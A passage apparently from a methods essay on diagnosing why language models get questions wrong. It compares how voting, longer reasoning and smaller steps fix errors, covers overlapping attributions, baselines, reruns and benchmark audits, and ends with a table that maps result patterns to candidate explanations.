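| Voting, longer reasoning, smaller steps | 17 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| Longer reasoning, smaller steps, voting | 4 | 23 | 5 | 8 |
| Smaller steps, voting, longer reasoning | 10 | 5 | 17 | 8 |

Whichever remedy comes first appears to be the main one. A reader who saw only the top row would think the model mostly suffers from random lapses, and one who saw only the bottom row would think it can't manage long problems.

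Recording every remedy that works avoids this. Voting fixes 17 errors, longer reasoning fixes 23 and smaller steps fix 17, whatever order we test them in. These add up to 57, more than the 40 errors, because 20 errors have more than one remedy. Epidemiologists meet the same problem when a disease has several causes, and *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the shares credited to each exposure can add up to more than 100%. Each share describes what would happen if we changed one thing, so nobody should present the shares as parts of a whole.

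Remedies can also work only in combination. GPT-4o-mini's letter counts, for example, improved mostly when the letters were separated and the model also wrote out its reasoning. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* handles the same problem in medicine by defining an outcome for each person under every combination of risk factors. Applying this approach to three remedies, each on or off, means testing each question under eight conditions. Suppose that longer reasoning and smaller steps together fix 3 of the 8 remaining errors, and that experts find the answer key is wrong for 2 more. Then only 3 of the original 40 errors might come from a defective representation, and a learned prior or a limit of the architecture could still explain those.

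The counts mean little without a baseline. Suppose a plain rerun with no remedy gets 9 of the 40 errors right and 9 of the 60 right answers wrong. Accuracy stays at 60%, but someone who reran only the errors would see only the nine corrections. Longer reasoning corrected 23 errors, 14 more than the plain rerun. Reruns matter even without random sampling. When Yang and Hou lowered a token limit from 8,192 to 2,048 at temperature zero, two wrong answers out of 450 became right, and they attribute no benefit to the smaller limit. The experimenter should run every condition many times on all 100 questions to also count the right answers that each remedy turns wrong.

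The questions must be hard enough to leave room for the score to rise. Here, a remedy that removes half of the errors adds 20 points. On an easier set with four errors, it would add two points, which chance could easily hide.

Comparisons also need the same questions on both sides. Ansari and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Sol's score on one physics set rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after their audit removed 86 of the 202 questions. The average number of right answers fell from about 96 to 91, so the whole rise came from the smaller set. Removing flawed questions is reasonable, but the audit covered only questions that the model had failed. Flawed questions that the model happened to pass stayed in, so the new score is probably somewhat too high.

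The table below assumes that the experimenter has these controls in place. "All remedies fail" includes combinations of remedies.

| Pattern of results | Explanations still open |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning helps, and the added steps are sound | Too few reasoning tokens before |
| Longer reasoning helps, but the steps do not support the answer | Guessing; search; a remembered answer |
| No gain from a higher limit, and many responses still reach it | Budget still too small; looping |
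| No gain from a higher limit, and responses stay short | Computation offered but not used |
| Accuracy falls as the experimenter lengthens the reasoning | Poor use of computation; a side effect of the changed prompt |
| Voting helps, longer reasoning does not | Random lapses; guessing with a slight preference for the right answer |
| Some samples are right, but voting fails | Lucky guesses; a sound method that the model rarely chooses; a learned prior |
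| Smaller steps help, longer reasoning does not | Poor planning or tracking; hints in the way someone split the task |
| All remedies fail, and several models agree on another answer | Wrong key; a prior that the models share |
| All remedies fail, and the models disagree with one another | Ambiguous question; guessing on a task that none of them can do |
| All remedies fail, experts confirm the key, and invented content removes the error | A learned prior |
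| All remedies fail, experts confirm the key, invented content changes nothing, and a similar network can learn the task | Wrong procedure; defective representation; missing knowledge |
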